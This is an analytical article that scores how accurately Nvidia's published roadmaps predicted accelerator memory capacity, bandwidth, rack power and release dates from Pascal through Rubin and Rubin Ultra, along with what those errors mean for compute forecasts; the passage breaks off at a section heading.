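# The reliability of roadmaps for AI accelerator memory and rack power, and what it means for compute forecasts

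## What a hardware roadmap promises and how to score it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that train and run neural networks. The firms that design accelerators, make memory for them or build data centres around them publish roadmaps, which are plans for products not yet on sale. Roadmaps cover how much memory the next accelerator will carry, how much electricity a rack of them will draw, and when customers can have it. Nvidia, the largest seller, shows its plans two or three years ahead. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the company's GTC developer conference in March 2025 that it does this because buyers have to arrange land, power and capital years before the machines arrive, and he did not want to surprise them (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*).

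Forecasters of AI progress use the same plans to estimate how much training compute the world will have in a given year, how many chips the memory supply allows, how many racks fit on a site with a fixed power connection, and how large a model one rack can hold. These estimates depend heavily on two quantities, the memory on each accelerator and the power of each rack. Both break down into simpler terms, each of which can be wrong separately.

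### Memory per package

A language model consists of billions or trillions of stored numbers, its weights. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), the accelerator reads the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, and then adds the new token's entries to the cache. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, conclude that memory speed limits most language-model serving, with the arithmetic units waiting for data.

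Ordinary server memory (DDR) is cheap and roomy but too slow for AI accelerators. SRAM, the memory built into the processor, is very fast but takes up too much silicon. NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) records Huang at GTC 2026 comparing the 500 megabytes on one Groq inference chip with the 288 gigabytes (GB) on one of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls between DDR and SRAM in speed and capacity. Its makers stack memory dies (DRAM) vertically and place the stack right beside the processor, with more than a thousand wires between them in the HBM3E generation. Wiring that dense works only over very short distances, so the stacks have to line the processor's edge, and according to Patel and colleagues only two of the four edges are free for memory. That limits how many stacks fit and pushes designers towards taller stacks and denser dies.

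The capacity of a package, meaning one accelerator as installed with its processor silicon and its HBM, is then a simple product:

memory per package = stacks × dies per stack × gigabytes per die

*NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) gave Rubin, Nvidia's accelerator for 2026, eight memory stacks, each twelve dies high. Micron (2026) lists the 12-high HBM4 stack that it designed for Rubin at 36 GB, which confirms the height and works out to 3 GB per die. Support for the count of eight comes from a press report, in which TrendForce (2025) relayed an account of Rubin's unveiling in October 2025. The package total is therefore 8 × 12 × 3 = 288 GB, which matches Huang's figure. A rack of 72 packages holds 20,736 GB, which agrees with the 20.7 terabytes (TB) that Nvidia gives for the rack.

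An accelerator's memory capacity can take only certain values. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, permits HBM4 stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies, with dies of 24 or 32 gigabits (3 or 4 GB). A design with eight stacks of twelve 3 GB dies has 288 GB. Falling back to 8-high stacks cuts that to 192 GB, while moving to 16-high stacks gives 384 GB, or 512 GB with 4 GB dies. Memory plans therefore tend to miss by a quarter or a third rather than by a few per cent. Plans with the same total can also carry different risks, since a 48 GB stack may be sixteen 3 GB dies or twelve 4 GB dies.

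Stack height is hard to deliver because every extra die needs another bond. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks with eight bonds will be good, and about 85% of those with sixteen. Patel and colleagues present this calculation as a simplification and expect real losses to be worse, because small misalignments that are acceptable in a short stack can add up and make a tall one fail.

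### From chip power to rack power

Accelerators account for the largest part of a rack's power, but not all of it. In March 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that one Rubin package would draw 1,800 watts, or about 130 kilowatts (kW) for the 72 in a rack. The rack also holds 36 central processors, network cards, and the switches that connect the packages into one machine. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) counts six Nvidia chip designs on the platform, including the accelerator. Power supplies and voltage regulators lose some electricity as heat, and any fans or pumps inside the rack also use power. Hashrate Index, a trade publication, reports that the finished Rubin rack draws about 190 kW in an efficiency setting (Max-Q) and about 230 kW in a performance setting (Max-P). The estimated power for the accelerators is roughly two thirds of the lower figure. This comparison is rough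 because it combines an analyst's early estimate with a later press figure, but it shows that chip power multiplied by chip count can fall well short of rack power.

The rack figure omits some of the load. Huang told the 2025 audience that in a cluster of 250,000 accelerators, each one needs six optical transceivers (the plugs that turn electrical signals into light) at 30 watts apiece. That adds 180 watts per accelerator, or 180 megawatts for a million of them, and most of those plugs sit in network switches elsewhere in the building. Fans inside an air-cooled server count towards the rack's power, but the pumps and chillers that serve a liquid-cooled rack count towards the site's. Two racks with equal ratings can therefore need different amounts of site power. The Rubin rack, for example, accepts water at 45°C, which, according to Hashrate Index, lets sites in most climates do without chillers.

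Even for one rack, "power" can mean three things. Nameplate power is the manufacturer's rated maximum draw. Provisioned power is what the site operator sets aside for the rack in cables, backup and cooling. Measured power is the metered draw, which varies with the rack's workload. The gaps between them can be large. At GTC 2026 Huang said power was being "squandered" in AI data centres and put the possible gain at a factor of two, though he was introducing Nvidia's own software for recovering that power.

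Vendors seldom specify which of the three they mean. In a 2025 speech, Huang announced a 600 kW rack for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, and later equated ten such racks with six megawatts. A site planner would treat provisioned power the same way, but Huang did not label the figure. Anyone who compares an announced nameplate figure with a meter reading will wrongly conclude that the vendor missed its target.

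### Who publishes roadmaps and what they gain

Chip designers publish roadmaps to reassure customers and suppliers. Partners need "trust, no surprises, and confidence in execution", according to Nvidia's *GTC2025 Highlights* (2025). Patel and colleagues think Nvidia showed Kyber, its planned denser rack, early for the same reason, since suppliers would need time to prepare the rack's separate power and cooling cabinets. An optimistic roadmap also helps Nvidia compete, because customers waiting for its next product are not buying a rival's. But those customers may stop buying Nvidia's current product. Huang joked in 2025 that he was the "chief revenue destroyer" after remarking that, once the Blackwell generation shipped in volume, nobody would take the older Hopper chips even as a gift.

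Nvidia also attaches disclaimers to its figures. It marks a chart in the Rubin datasheet "Projected performance subject to change". Spheron (2026), a cloud company that takes pre-orders for Rubin, found in August 2026 that Nvidia still labelled its specification table preliminary.

Memory makers sell to a few very large buyers and compete to qualify for each new accelerator, so they gain by seeming furthest ahead. Their press releases often combine products at different stages. Micron's March 2026 announcement covers volume shipments of its 36 GB, 12-high stack and, in the next paragraph, customer samples of a 48 GB, 16-high one, so a careless reader would date 16-high memory a generation too early. The trailing firm has the strongest reason to make bold promises. Patel and colleagues accuse Samsung of promoting the most aggressive technology to catch up, then failing to deliver it. This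 is a harsh judgment from outsiders, but it fits the incentive.

JEDEC publishes limits rather than plans, and buyers and sellers write them together. Barry Wagner, who chairs its HBM subcommittee, works at Nvidia, which buys HBM. Limits make poor forecasts, and a forecaster who treated the HBM4 standard as a prediction would have overestimated capacity and underestimated speed. The standard allows 64 GB per stack, but in March 2026 Micron was still only sampling 48 GB stacks. It also specifies speeds up to 8 gigabits per second per pin, and by then Micron was shipping parts that ran above 11.

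Analysts sell only forecasts. SemiAnalysis charges for its articles and chip-by-chip models, so it gains from detail that nobody else has yet, much of it from unnamed people in the supply chain. It loses little by being cautious. When describing the most distant system in *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) warn that the roadmap is "highly likely to shift". Such firms are often the only source on unreleased products, and their figures count as reported, not confirmed, until the maker publishes its own.

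### Four ways to miss

A roadmap can give a value that turns out to be too low. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that Rubin would have 288 GB of memory and 13 TB per second of memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. By January 2026 the company was giving a bandwidth of 22 TB per second, with the capacity unchanged.

The date can be wrong, and whether it is depends largely on which event it describes. SK hynix shipped samples of 12-high HBM4 in March 2025, according to All About Circuits, while Micron began volume shipments of its own version in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia described Rubin as in "full production" in January 2026, but partners would not have products until the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

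A product can also arrive on time, with the right specification, but in numbers too small to matter. Patel and colleagues expect this of one optically linked Rubin Ultra system, which they think Nvidia will build in low volume for testing. A shortfall in volume can cause a larger error in a forecast of total compute than a shortfall in memory, and it is harder to detect because vendors seldom promise unit counts for a single product.

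A number in a roadmap can stay the same while its definition changes. A Blackwell package contains two compute dies, and until 2025 Nvidia called the whole package one GPU. At GTC 2025 Huang called that a mistake and said that from Rubin onwards each die would count as a GPU. Nvidia therefore named the Rubin rack "NVL144", although it had 72 packages, the same as the Blackwell rack. In January 2026 the company went back to counting packages and called the rack Vera Rubin NVL72 in its launch release (NVIDIA, 2026). Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, told journalists that the aim was consistency with Blackwell. Nvidia later reused the larger labels with new meanings.

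| Label | Meaning at GTC 2025 | Meaning at GTC 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | One Blackwell rack, 72 packages | One Oberon rack (the current design), 72 packages |
| NVL144 | One Rubin rack, 72 packages with 144 dies | One Kyber rack, 144 packages |
| NVL576 | One Rubin Ultra rack, 144 packages with 576 dies | Eight Oberon racks joined by optical links, 576 packages |

"NVL576" thus came to cover four times as many packages in eight times as many racks. The naming caused confusion from the start. Tom's Hardware divided the Rubin Ultra rack's announced memory bandwidth, 4.6 petabytes per second, by 576 and was puzzled to get 8 TB per second per GPU, less than Rubin's 13. The 8 TB figure was per die, whereas Rubin's 13 was per package. Dividing by the rack's 144 packages gives about 32 TB per second each, well over double Rubin's figure.

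Shipment counts have the same problem. According to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025), Huang said at GTC 2025 that the four largest cloud companies had bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, in 2025. The 2025 purchases were 1.4 times the 2024 number if counted in packages and 2.8 times if counted in dies. In October 2025 he compared 4 million Hopper GPUs over that generation's life with 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, according to the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October*. He was counting two GPUs per package, so the 20 million GPUs are 10 million packages. A forecaster who multiplied 20 million by the performance or memory of a whole package would get a total twice as high as it should be.

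Patel and colleagues object that Nvidia's headline speeds assume a trick for skipping zeros that nobody uses, which raises the H100's figure from 989 trillion operations per second to 1,979 trillion. But if the announced and delivered figures are inflated by the same factor, it cancels out when one is divided by the other.

### The scoring rule

Three numbers are enough to score an entry in a roadmap.

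The ratio is the delivered value divided by the announced value. The delivered value is the figure for the product that customers receive in volume, not for samples or models shown on stage. Both values must use the same unit. Memory is measured in gigabytes per package, and power in nameplate kilowatts per rack, for racks of the same kind. A ratio of 1.0 is a hit, and 0.75 means the delivered value was a quarter below the announced value.

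The slip is the number of months from the promised date to volume delivery. Vendors often promise a half-year rather than a specific month, so the promised date is then the last month of that half-year, which gives the vendor the benefit of the doubt.

The lead time is the number of months from the announcement to the promised date. A short lead time makes a prediction easier, so a datasheet printed a few weeks before launch should be right. If a vendor revises a figure before launch, the first announcement keeps its score, and the revision gets a separate score with a shorter lead time.

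In March 2025, Nvidia announced that Rubin would have 288 GB of memory and arrive in the second half of 2026, a lead time of 21 months to the end of that window. The January 2026 specification also lists 288 GB, so the ratio of specified to announced memory is 1.0. The slip is zero if volume deliveries begin by December 2026. The rack's GPU count also scores 1.0, because both the announced and current designs have 72 packages. Using the numbers in the product names would wrongly give 72/144, or 0.5.

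## Announced and delivered memory in Nvidia accelerators, from Pascal to Rubin

Nvidia published plans for its data-centre chips freely from 2012 to 2017, kept them private for some years, and resumed publishing them at the end of 2023, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). For products launched in between, such as the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, the first public memory figure came at launch, when Nvidia already had working chips, so the accuracy of those figures is weak evidence of how well Nvidia forecasts memory.

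The table applies the scoring rule to each generation. It also covers memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory, because Nvidia changes bandwidth more often than capacity.

| Product (date of announcement) | Announced memory, bandwidth | Promised for (lead time) | Delivered or final figures | Capacity ratio | Bandwidth ratio | Slip, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
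| Volta (March 2013) | no capacity, 1 TB/s | no date | 16 GB, 0.9 TB/s (V100) | – | 0.90 | – |
| Pascal (March 2015) | 32 GB, 0.75 to 1 TB/s | 2016 (21 months) | 16 GB, 0.72 TB/s (P100) | 0.50 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 0 to +3 |
| Volta (March 2015) | none | 2018 (45 months) | 16 GB, 0.9 TB/s (V100) | – | – | −15 |
| A100 (May 2020) | 40 GB, 1.6 TB/s | at launch (0) | 40 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| H100 (March 2022) | 80 GB, 3 TB/s | third quarter 2022 (6 months) | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.12 | +1 |
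| H200 (November 2023) | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s | second quarter 2024 (7 months) | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 to +1 |
| B200 (March 2024) | 192 GB, 8 TB/s | end of 2024 (9 months) | 192 GB, 8 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 to +1 |
| B300 (March 2025) | 288 GB, 8 TB/s | second half 2025 (9 months) | 288 GB, 8 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rubin (March 2025) | 288 GB, 13 TB/s | second half 2026 (21 months) | 288 GB, 19.2 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.48 | 0 |
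| Rubin, revised (January 2026) | 288 GB, 22 TB/s | second half 2026 (11 months) | 288 GB, 19.2 TB/s | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Rubin in the eight-package HGX server (June 2026) | 288 GB, 22 TB/s | second half 2026 (6 months) | about 250 GB, 16 TB/s | 0.87 | 0.74 | – |
| Rubin CPX (September 2025) | 128 GB | end of 2026 (15 months) | missing from the March 2026 roadmap | – | – | – |

Nvidia published the delivered figures and, from the A100 onwards, the announced ones. The March 2015 figures for Pascal come from journalists who read them off keynote slides and disagree about the bandwidth. The zero slip recorded for Rubin depends on a statement by an Nvidia executive, which a trade report contradicts.

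### Pascal and Volta, 2013 to 2018

In March 2013, the last design on Nvidia's roadmap was Volta, whose selling point was stacked DRAM mounted on the processor's package. Smith (2013), in *NVIDIA Updates GPU Roadmap; Announces Volta Family For Beyond 2014*, reported a target of 1 TB per second, over three times the bandwidth of Nvidia's fastest card at the time. Nvidia gave no memory capacity or release date. The missing date did not surprise Smith, because Kepler had slipped from 2011 to 2012 and its successor Maxwell from 2013 to 2014, and Nvidia's launches depended on when the chip manufacturer TSMC had a new process ready. He also doubted that all of a card's memory would fit on the package and guessed that the stacked DRAM might serve as a small, fast pool in front of ordinary memory.

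A year later, Huang replaced Volta, which the industry had expected around 2016, with a new design called Pascal, according to EnterpriseTech's *Future Nvidia 'Pascal' GPUs Pack 3D Memory, Homegrown Interconnect* (2014). Pascal took over Volta's stacked memory and a feature planned for Maxwell, and Nvidia moved Volta back with no announced features left. AnandTech (2014) noticed that the target of 1 TB per second had also disappeared, and suspected that Nvidia did not yet know how much bandwidth customers would pay for. The test card on display had all its memory on the package, which settled Smith's doubt. A 2013 forecast that Nvidia would sell stacked memory by 2016 was right, but one tied to the name Volta was off by a year or more.

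Huang first gave a memory capacity for Pascal in March 2015. HPCwire's *GTC15 Keynote Highlights 10x GPU Computing Growth* (2015) reported that he promised three times the bandwidth of Maxwell and nearly three times the memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Talks Titan X, Next-Gen Pascal, Deep Learning And Elon Musk* (2015) put the memory at up to 32 GB, or 2.7 times the 12 GB on the Titan X, the largest Maxwell card. The promised bandwidth is less clear because it depends on which Maxwell card Huang used as the baseline. The Titan X had a memory bandwidth of 336 GB per second, and three times that is about 1 TB per second. DVHardware (2015), a hardware-news site, reported 750 GB per second, which would be three times a round 250.

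By November 2015 the headline memory figure had halved to 16 GB. At a conference in Japan, Nvidia described its top Pascal product as having four 4 GB stacks and a bandwidth of 1 TB per second. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Details "Pascal" Some More at GTC Japan* (2015) added that the chip could support up to 32 GB, so the professional cards might still reach it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reveals Details On Pascal GPU With Up To 16GB Of HBM2* expected the same of the Quadro and Tesla lines. But the card from Tesla, Nvidia's data-centre brand, arrived with 16 GB.

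That card was the P100, announced in April 2016. NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) lists 16 GB of memory, in four stacks of four 1 GB dies, and a peak bandwidth of 720 GB per second (732 in the specification table). Reaching 32 GB with the same dies would have taken eight per stack, so the capacity error came entirely from stack height. The bandwidth error came from the speed of each data wire. The P100 has 4,096 data wires to its memory, and each carried about 1.4 gigabits per second instead of the 2 needed to reach 1 TB per second. Nvidia still described the result as three times the bandwidth of the M40, its Maxwell data-centre card, but its own table lists the M40 at 288 GB per second, which makes the P100 two and a half times as fast.

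The roadmap was more accurate about the P100's release date than about its memory. NVIDIA's *Five Architectural Breakthroughs Enable Servers to Deliver Over 12x Greater Performance* (2016) promised the P100 in June 2016 in the DGX-1, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, and from early 2017 in other manufacturers' servers. June was within the year promised in the roadmap, though volume delivery probably came a little later.

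Customers eventually got 32 GB of stacked memory with Volta rather than Pascal. Feldman (2018), in *NVIDIA Refreshes V100 GPUs, Upgrades DGX Lineup*, reported that the V100's memory doubled from 16 to 32 GB in March 2018, fifteen months after the end of Pascal's promised year. The first V100 reached 900 GB per second, short of the 1 TB per second originally promised, and TOP500's *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* called the memory perhaps the chip's least impressive component. Nvidia's data-centre cards passed 1 TB per second only with the V100S, a faster variant from late 2019.

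Volta is the only product in the table that came early. In 2015 Nvidia projected it for 2018, a date that PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* (2017) mentioned when Huang unveiled the chip in May 2017. *A Brief Introduction of the New NVIDIA Tesla V100*, a blog post by the reseller Exxact, gave the third quarter of 2017 as the expected delivery date. The V100 was fifteen months early measured from December 2018, as the scoring rule requires, but only about four months early measured from January 2018. Much of its apparent lead therefore comes from the rule, which counts a projection that names only a year as due in December.

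The 2013 plan was more accurate on arithmetic than on memory. Nvidia had plotted Volta at roughly 24 billion double-precision operations per second per watt. The Volta V100 performs 7.5 trillion a second, according to NVIDIA's slide deck *Deep Learning AI In the Enterprise*, and draws up to 300 watts, which gives 25 billion per second per watt. But a target with no date is easy to meet, because the vendor can hold the name back until a chip comes close. Smith (2017) noted in *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* that the 2013 sequence of Maxwell then Volta had become Maxwell, Pascal and Volta.

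### Launch figures and the Blackwell delay

From the A100 to the B300, Nvidia always delivered the memory capacity it had announced, with lead times of zero to nine months. This is partly because it builds a margin into the figures it announces. The A100 and H100 both have room for six memory stacks but use five, so Nvidia can still sell a package with one bad stack. The published capacities, 40 GB for the A100 and 80 GB for the H100, count only five stacks.

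Launch figures understate how much memory a generation will end up with. Nvidia doubled the A100's memory to 80 GB six months after launch, and had doubled the V100's after ten months. The H200, a Hopper chip with 141 GB, was announced twenty months after the 80 GB H100, and Blackwell went from 192 GB to 288 GB in a year. A forecaster who uses the launch figure for a whole generation will therefore underestimate the memory of later units by a third to a half, even though every individual announcement scores 1.0.

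Blackwell's schedule slipped in 2024. In March Nvidia announced the B200 with 192 GB and said partners would offer products with it later that year. In May Huang told investors that shipments would begin in the quarter ending in July and grow in the next one. In August the company disclosed that it had changed one of the chip's masks, the templates that print circuits onto silicon, because too few of the chips were usable. It moved the production ramp to the quarter ending in January 2025. Huang later acknowledged that the design flaw was Nvidia's fault.

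Blackwell slipped by at most a month against the loose promise of March and by about three months against the more specific one of May. The 72-package racks took longer, reaching volume in the first half of 2025. The fault was in the processor, so the memory specification never changed. Blackwell therefore had a perfect capacity ratio in a year when it delivered far fewer units than investors had expected in the summer. A forecast of total compute would have been wrong for a reason that could not be seen in the memory figures.

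Blackwell's nominal and usable memory capacities differ, so a comparison should list them separately. Each package has eight stacks of eight 3 GB dies, for a nominal 192 GB. Nvidia lists 1,440 GB for its eight-package DGX B200 server, or 180 GB per package, and 13.4 TB for the GB200 rack, or 186 GB per package. The missing 6 to 12 GB is most likely spare capacity to cover faulty regions. The datasheet figures are 3 to 6% below the announced 192 GB because they give usable rather than nominal capacity, so the gap doesn't mean Nvidia missed its announced specification. For the H200, Nvidia announced the usable figure from the start, 141 GB from stacks that hold 144 GB. Estimates of how many stacks memory makers must produce should use nominal capacity, and estimates of which models fit should use usable capacity.

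The B300 (Blackwell Ultra) replaced the 8-high stacks with 12-high ones to reach 288 GB, and the first racks went to the cloud company CoreWeave in July 2025, at the start of the promised half-year. The Next Platform's article mistakenly lists the B200 at 288 GB too, which would hide the whole increase between the two products in any dataset that copied the figure.

### Rubin

Nvidia announced Rubin and the B300 on the same day in March 2025, each with 288 GB of memory. Rubin's capacity has not changed since. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described the base Rubin package as shipping with 288 GB, and Nvidia's current page for the 72-package rack matches that figure.

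Nvidia raised its bandwidth target for Vera Rubin from 13 TB per second in March 2025 to 20.5 by September and 22 in January 2026, then cut it to 19.2, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). Nvidia could change the target so freely because bandwidth depends on how fast each data wire runs. Eight HBM4 stacks have 16,384 data wires in total, so the original 13 TB per second required 6.3 gigabits per second on each wire, less than the 8 that JEDEC adopted as the HBM4 standard in April 2025. Reaching 22 TB per second required 10.7.

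Competition seems to have driven the increase. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's view that Nvidia wanted to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X, then specified at 19.6 TB per second. (The article's claim that Rubin uses 8-high stacks must be wrong, since those would give only 192 GB.) Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, a German article, reports that Nvidia's demands on the memory makers rose from 9 gigabits per second per wire to 10 and then about 11 during 2025.

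The first sign of a retreat was a rumour in February 2026, when an analyst who posts as Jukan wrote that Nvidia had lowered the memory speed it required because suppliers could not otherwise make enough. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumor* repeated the claim, along with reports that Micron would supply no HBM4 for Rubin. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Micron's announcement a month later that it was shipping in volume a stack designed for Rubin. Archived copies of Nvidia's product page show that its public figure stayed at 22 TB per second until some time between 1 and 11 September. According to TechRadar, the company issued no press release and gave no explanation for the change.

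HBM4 supply is still the most plausible reason for the cut. IT之家's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升*, the Chinese report that brought the edit to light, argues that a lower speed threshold lets more HBM4 stacks qualify, so more accelerators can be finished. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* reports a cut from 10.75 to 9.375 gigabits per second per wire, which matches the published bandwidths. Hardwareluxx cites analysts who put it at 11.7 to 9.6. Those may be the speeds Nvidia asked suppliers to guarantee, set somewhat above the system's running speed, though neither outlet says so.

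Nvidia also reduced the speed of NVLink, the connection between packages in a rack, from 3.6 to 3 TB per second. Hardwareluxx attributes this cut, which memory supply cannot explain, to signals that became unreliable at the planned frequency. The rack's advertised arithmetic speed stayed the same, so it now has about 13% less memory bandwidth per operation than Nvidia told buyers in January.

The eight-package server, HGX Rubin NVL8, also lost capacity. Its listed memory fell from 2.3 TB to 2 TB and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB per second, or about 250 GB and 16 TB per second for each package. TechRadar suggests that Nvidia may have fitted eight smaller stacks running at roughly JEDEC's standard speed, or switched off one stack in eight, as it did on the H100. Both explanations fit the listed capacity, since seven stacks of 36 GB hold 252 GB and eight stacks of 32 GB (eight dies of 4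 GB each) hold 256 GB, and either rounds to 2 TB for the server. Nvidia has not said which it did, and its per-package table still listed 288 GB and 22 TB per second, which no longer match the server totals. Memory per Rubin package now has two values, depending on the system, so a forecast has to account for which kind a buyer ordered.

No independent benchmark has yet measured the bandwidth that shipping racks achieve. The best evidence that 19.2 TB per second describes real hardware is that Nvidia made the edit just as autumn production shipments were due to begin.

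Sources disagree on whether those shipments count as volume. According to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice-president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, said in Washington on 1 December 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, its fastest ramp ever. A few weeks earlier, *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量*, in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, had cited unnamed industry sources who said that an HBM4 shortage had delayed Rubin's volume phase from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027, with the Blackwell GB300 still making up most shipments.

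The accounts differ less than they seem to, because Rubin could be shipping at Buck's rate and still be a smaller product than Blackwell. Buck's thousand racks a month contain 72,000 packages, while the four largest cloud companies' Blackwell purchases for 2025, 1.8 million packages by Huang's count, average 150,000 a month. Rubin arrived on time under the scoring rule, because an on-the-record monthly figure outweighs unnamed sources, but a forecaster who assumed that Rubin would dominate Nvidia's shipments in the second half of 2026 would have overestimated compute.

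### Plans that changed underneath: X100 and Rubin CPX

The roadmap Nvidia showed investors in October 2023 gave product names and years but no memory figures. It listed an X100 and a GX200 for 2025. The Next Platform's writer first thought the X was a recycled codename, then acknowledged that it might be a placeholder, and in 2026 concluded that these products had turned out to be Blackwell.

The Next Platform's identification of X100 is doubtful, because the same 2023 roadmap had a B100 in its 2024 column, and Nvidia announced Blackwell, with a B100 among its products, in 2024. X100 therefore more likely stood for the architecture after Blackwell. If so, Blackwell Ultra, which is the same architecture with taller memory stacks, took the 2025 place, and the new design, Rubin, came a year later than planned. That is a slip of twelve months, compared with about zero on The Next Platform's reading.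 The difference matters because Nvidia promised a new product every year at the same time, and it has kept to that schedule by counting refreshes.

The next roadmap, in June 2024, was more specific. It named Rubin, placed it in 2026 and showed it with eight stacks of HBM4. All three details proved correct, with a lead time of thirty months, although Nvidia had not yet committed to a stack height or speed.

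Rubin CPX had the opposite history. Nvidia unveiled it in September 2025 as a cheaper companion to Rubin for generating video and reading inputs of a million tokens or more. It was due at the end of 2026 with 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used on graphics cards. Six months after the announcement, it was absent from the roadmap that Huang showed at GTC 2026, which listed racks of Groq inference chips among that year's products. The Next Platform warned against writing CPX off and speculated that it could work alongside the Groq chips.

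The ratio and the slip cannot be calculated for an outcome like this one, because there is no delivered value. A forecast of compute or memory should count zero CPX units for 2026. CPX was to use GDDR7, which comes from a different supply than HBM, so a forecaster who had counted on it to ease the HBM shortage would have been wrong about that too.

### Where the errors fall

Lead time alone does not explain how much of its announced memory Nvidia delivered. Nvidia announced the memory for both Pascal and Rubin 21 months before the end of their promised windows. Pascal delivered half the announced capacity, and Rubin delivered all of it. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they rule out discounting announced capacity by a fixed percentage per year of lead time.

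A better predictor is how far the announced figure went beyond what memory makers could already produce. Pascal's 32 GB required eight-die stacks of HBM2, which no one was selling in March 2015. Rubin's 288 GB needed only the arrangement of stacks and dies that Nvidia was about to ship in the B300. HBM4 was new, but Nvidia kept the capacity constant while raising the speed. Rubin's exact match with its announced capacity is therefore weak evidence of how Nvidia would do with a capacity that nobody had built.

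When a package in the table first shipped with a different memory capacity from the one Nvidia had announced, the capacity was always lower. Nvidia later released larger versions of some packages, keeping the name for the V100 and A100 and changing it for the H200 and B300. Bandwidth has ended up both above and below the announced figures. Rubin's final bandwidth is 48% above the first announcement and 13% below the last one before shipment, so the later forecast was the overoptimistic one. Stack height has to be settled early because it fixes the design of the package, whereas wire speed can change up to the last weeks. Forecasters should expect a bandwidth figure published more than a year before shipment to change by tens of per cent, in either direction.

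Dates have two kinds of error that need separate treatment. Once Nvidia has named a product and given a half-year for it, the product usually arrives within about three months of that window, partly because the window is wide. Changes to the order of generations cause much larger errors. Kepler and Maxwell each slipped a year, Volta came early after Nvidia had put Pascal ahead of it, and the product listed as X100, whose identity is unclear, probably took a year longer than planned. These changes show up long before release, and usually before Nvidia has published any memory figure.

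Like the memory target that Pascal missed, Rubin Ultra's called for a large increase in capacity and a memory generation that no one was yet selling. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a terabyte of memory for Rubin Ultra, about three and a half times what any Nvidia package then held. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has since tested versions with far less.

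## The revision of Rubin Ultra's planned one terabyte of memory

Nvidia announced one terabyte of memory for Rubin Ultra in the March 2025 keynote that also gave Rubin's capacity. It promised Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, up to 33 months later. By September 2026, outside reports put the package at between 192 and 384 GB. Only the one-terabyte figure comes from Nvidia, while the lower ones come from analysts, newspapers or unnamed people. The plan for Rubin Ultra cannot be fully scored yet, but the reports show which parts of it changed first.

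### The announced terabyte

*Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, from Data Center Dynamics, reported that each Rubin Ultra package was to join four compute dies and carry 1 TB of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. Each die would be close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Wccftech reported that the memory would be split across 16 stacks.

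Neither outlet gave a stack height, but the arithmetic leaves little choice. Sixteen stacks can reach a terabyte only at 64 GB each, and with 4 GB dies, the largest in JEDEC's HBM4 standard, that takes sixteen dies per stack:

16 stacks × 16 dies × 4 GB = 1,024 GB

Twelve-high stacks would have provided only 768 GB. The plan therefore needed stacks with a third more layers than the tallest Nvidia was about to ship, twice as many stacks as any Nvidia package then had, and a denser memory die.

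A year later, at GTC in March 2026, Nvidia showed a Rubin Ultra compute tray. *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, by Shilov, reported that each package had four compute dies (chiplets) and 1 TB of HBM4E, but did not quote Nvidia on the capacity. A metal heat spreader covered each package, so Shilov could not see how many dies or stacks it held, and he did not know whether Nvidia had sent the final design to the factory. He also thought the package looked rather small and wondered whether Nvidia had stacked the dies. The tray is therefore weak evidence that a four-die, 16-stack package existed.

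### Four compute dies become two

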